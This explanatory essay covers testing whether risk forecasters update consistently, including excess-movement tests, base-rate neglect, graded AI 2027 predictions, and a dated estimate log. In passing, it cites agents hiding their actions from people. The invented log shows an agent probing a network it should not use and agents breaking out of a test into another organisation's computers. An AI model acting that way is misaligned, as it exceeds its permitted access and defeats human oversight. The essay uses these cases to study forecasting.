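Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, would be suspicious in a single series. For an estimate that starts at 10%, a sound assessor has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. The panel would need more than 164 ten-point swings to exceed that limit, which would take over 41 years of quarterly reviews. The limit is deliberately cautious, but even a much lower one would be too high for a panel that meets four times a year to reach.

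The practical solution is to pool many series. For the pooled test, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take 75 series like the panel's. The series have to be independent, so one event that moves eight pathways at once counts roughly as one observation, not eight.

The test is harder to run for rare harms. An estimate that goes from 2% to 5.8% and back has a movement of only 0.003, so the panel would need about 1,000 such paths, which a national panel will never collect. It could instead ask each member for regular forecasts on hundreds of short-term questions and run the test on those.

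Too little movement is even harder to detect. In the earlier example of five quiet years, the estimate falls from 10% to zero with a movement of only 0.002, while uncertainty falls by 0.09. A sound assessor will show this pattern nine times out of ten, even though it looks like severe underreaction. In the tenth case the attack happens, and the jump to 100% provides nearly all the movement needed for average movement to equal the average fall in uncertainty.

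A panel can also pass these tests with useless estimates. If it published 10% at every review and never looked at any evidence, its estimates would show no movement, no fall in uncertainty and no trend up or down. The tests detect inconsistent updating, but they can't show whether the starting estimate was sensible.

They also need a known scale, which rules out the clocks. Readers can't judge whether a two-minute change is large or small until IMD says what a minute represents. Augenblick and Rabin show that the same is true of changes in an expected value, such as an expected date, unless the forecaster also says how uncertain it is.

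### How people usually go wrong

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. Prices on a large sports betting exchange came close to passing the test once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to move too much on others, so overreaction seems to be a fairly stable habit. A panel could use short-term forecasts to identify members who tend to overreact and give their sudden changes of mind less weight.

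One cause of excess movement is base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to prior beliefs. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models how this makes beliefs follow the latest evidence too closely, and how people can even become less sure of something after seeing evidence for it. For example, a panel member who gives the old odds half their proper weight is in effect taking their square root. A 90% belief has odds of 9, which shrink to 3. Supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 then raises the odds to only 4.5, so the belief falls to 82%.

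The effect on a rare harm is worse. A 2% estimate has odds of 1 to 49, which become 1 to 7. A news item with a likelihood ratio of 1, which should change nothing, then raises the estimate to 12.5%. Members who react this way will seem alarmed by every headline while appearing to respond to evidence.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If panel members do the same, they will make too much of the chatbot that says it wants to be free and too little of a verified finding that agents hide their actions from people. Rounding the figures for publication may remove some of the overreaction, but it won't correct the underreaction.

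### How forecasts of AI progress have done

The best-known graded forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Result |
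|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two versions of the forecast | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the group estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 it revised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a milestone that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would arrive after about 32 months, in December 2027. At 75%, it would arrive in August 2027.

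The grade depends on the graders' choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where reality stayed close to the scenario. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, but the group averaged within categories first because it thinks computing power is a weaker sign of how fast AI is improving. The time-horizon row has two results because the graph that the group published in 2025 contained an error. Progress was slow compared with that graph but slightly fast compared with the model's own central forecast, and the group published both figures. The group was grading its own predictions, so the scores deserve some caution, although it chose the less flattering average.

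Other forecasters were wrong in both directions. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers. The forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the result was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Whether people seem to overestimate or underestimate AI therefore depends on which of these results is checked.

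The AI Futures Project's expectations have also moved back and forth. During 2025 its members pushed their predicted dates later because capabilities rose more slowly than they had expected. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier.

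The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) used METR's figures to calculate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Early in the year, the group had graded this part of the scenario as behind schedule. All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

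The group's dates have moved both earlier and later, so they pass the first test, as far as such a short record can show. The second test requires the probability that each forecaster gave to a fixed claim, such as "by the end of 2028", at every update, so median dates alone are not enough. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether the project's uncertainty should shrink over the coming year. The reply was that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily grow, since disappointing progress would spread the likely dates over more years.

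Naam finds that real-world figures from OpenAI, which rose much more slowly than the benchmarks, also fall far behind AI 2027's predictions. Both grades could be right, because AI 2027 may underestimate the pace of research inside one company and greatly overestimate how quickly agents become reliable at ordinary tasks.

### Was November an overreaction?

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that many of the people who shortened their timelines after the METR report were repairing an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. This is the first test in plain words. If you could predict what the report would say, you should have changed your mind before it came out.

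The test allows some change, though, because independent confirmation of a company's claim is evidence. Suppose someone thought Anthropic's account was 70% likely to be accurate, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 50% if it was and 20% if it wasn't. That person should have said 41% before the report and 50% after it. Someone who went from 10% to 50% that day either had given the company's account almost no credence, which would need a reason, or hadn't been following the evidence.

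thezvi also worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. His own estimate for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. Late repair and overreaction look identical in a single update, since both are large moves in the direction of the news. They differ in what follows. After an overreaction, estimates should on average drift back towards where they started, while after a late repair they should stay or move further.

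### Why this record says little about rare harms

Nearly everything in these grades is a quantity that grows, such as a benchmark score, revenue or computing power. Forecasters can predict these well by extending a trend and adjusting it a little. Whether a severe cyberattack happens also depends on attackers' motives and defenders' mistakes, which a good forecaster of benchmark scores may know nothing about.

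Short-term forecasters also find out every few months that they were too fast or too slow, and they adjust. Nobody has had such feedback on loss of control, so a forecaster's method for it could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Some skills probably carry over, such as considering old evidence along with new, because forecasters tend to update too much on very different questions. A good short-term record is therefore a reason to trust how someone updates, but a much weaker reason to trust their starting estimate for a catastrophe.

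The panel can narrow the gap by forecasting smaller and more frequent harms of the same kind. It could ask members how likely each of 100 hospital groups is to lose a day's work to an AI-enabled attack this year. A member who says 2% for each expects two cases, and a member who says 10% expects ten. A single year could show which of them is closer, unless one attack on shared software hits dozens of the groups at once. The result would test the beliefs about attackers and defenders that both members use to estimate the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, though it would not settle that chance.

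### Keeping a record that others can check

All of these checks depend on records that most assessors don't keep, although keeping them costs little. The panel needs to write down each estimate with its date and deadline, the reason for any change, and the events it considered and decided not to act on. A log for the loss-of-control pathway might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Date | Event | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after |
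|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | A company's monitoring catches an agent exploring a network it should not use | 1.1 | 2.2%, previously 2.0% |
| 20 April | A new model sets a programming record, within the range the panel predicted | 1.0 | 2.2%, no change |
| 2 June | Outside testers find that new agents accept shutdown in realistic conditions | 0.8 | 1.8% |
| 14 July | Agents break out of a test and into another organisation's computers | 3 | 5.1% |

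A panel that published only its large changes would publish just the July entry. Readers would see only bad news and could not tell whether the panel had noticed the reassuring result in June.

The April entry is the type that assessors most often leave out. If programming ability later turns out to have been an early sign of trouble, the panel can find the decision, read the reason and check whether similar decisions were also mistakes. IMD could use such a log too, where one dated sentence would be enough to explain why it did not move its clock after the July attack, although it had named coordination between advanced AI systems as a possible reason to move it.

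The log should also separate changes of method from changes of evidence. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in August, it said it had looked for alternatives to METR's time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Its new methods use revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The panel should log a change like this on its own line, for example "10% to 13%, new method".

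A forecast can have a date and still be too vague to check. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, then makes it checkable by defining the term "very powerful AI" precisely and describing the progress that would have to come first. It puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 6%. The intermediate steps are the most useful part for an assessor, who can use milestones for 2026 to start checking a 2027 forecast a year early.

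Once the log has enough entries, the panel can use it to check its own probabilities. The two probabilities behind each likelihood ratio, combined with the panel's estimate at the time, give the chance it assigned to each event. If it gave 20 different events a 10% chance, it should have expected about two to happen. If eight happened, the panel doesn't understand the field as well as its probabilities imply, and it should correct them before it updates on the next event.
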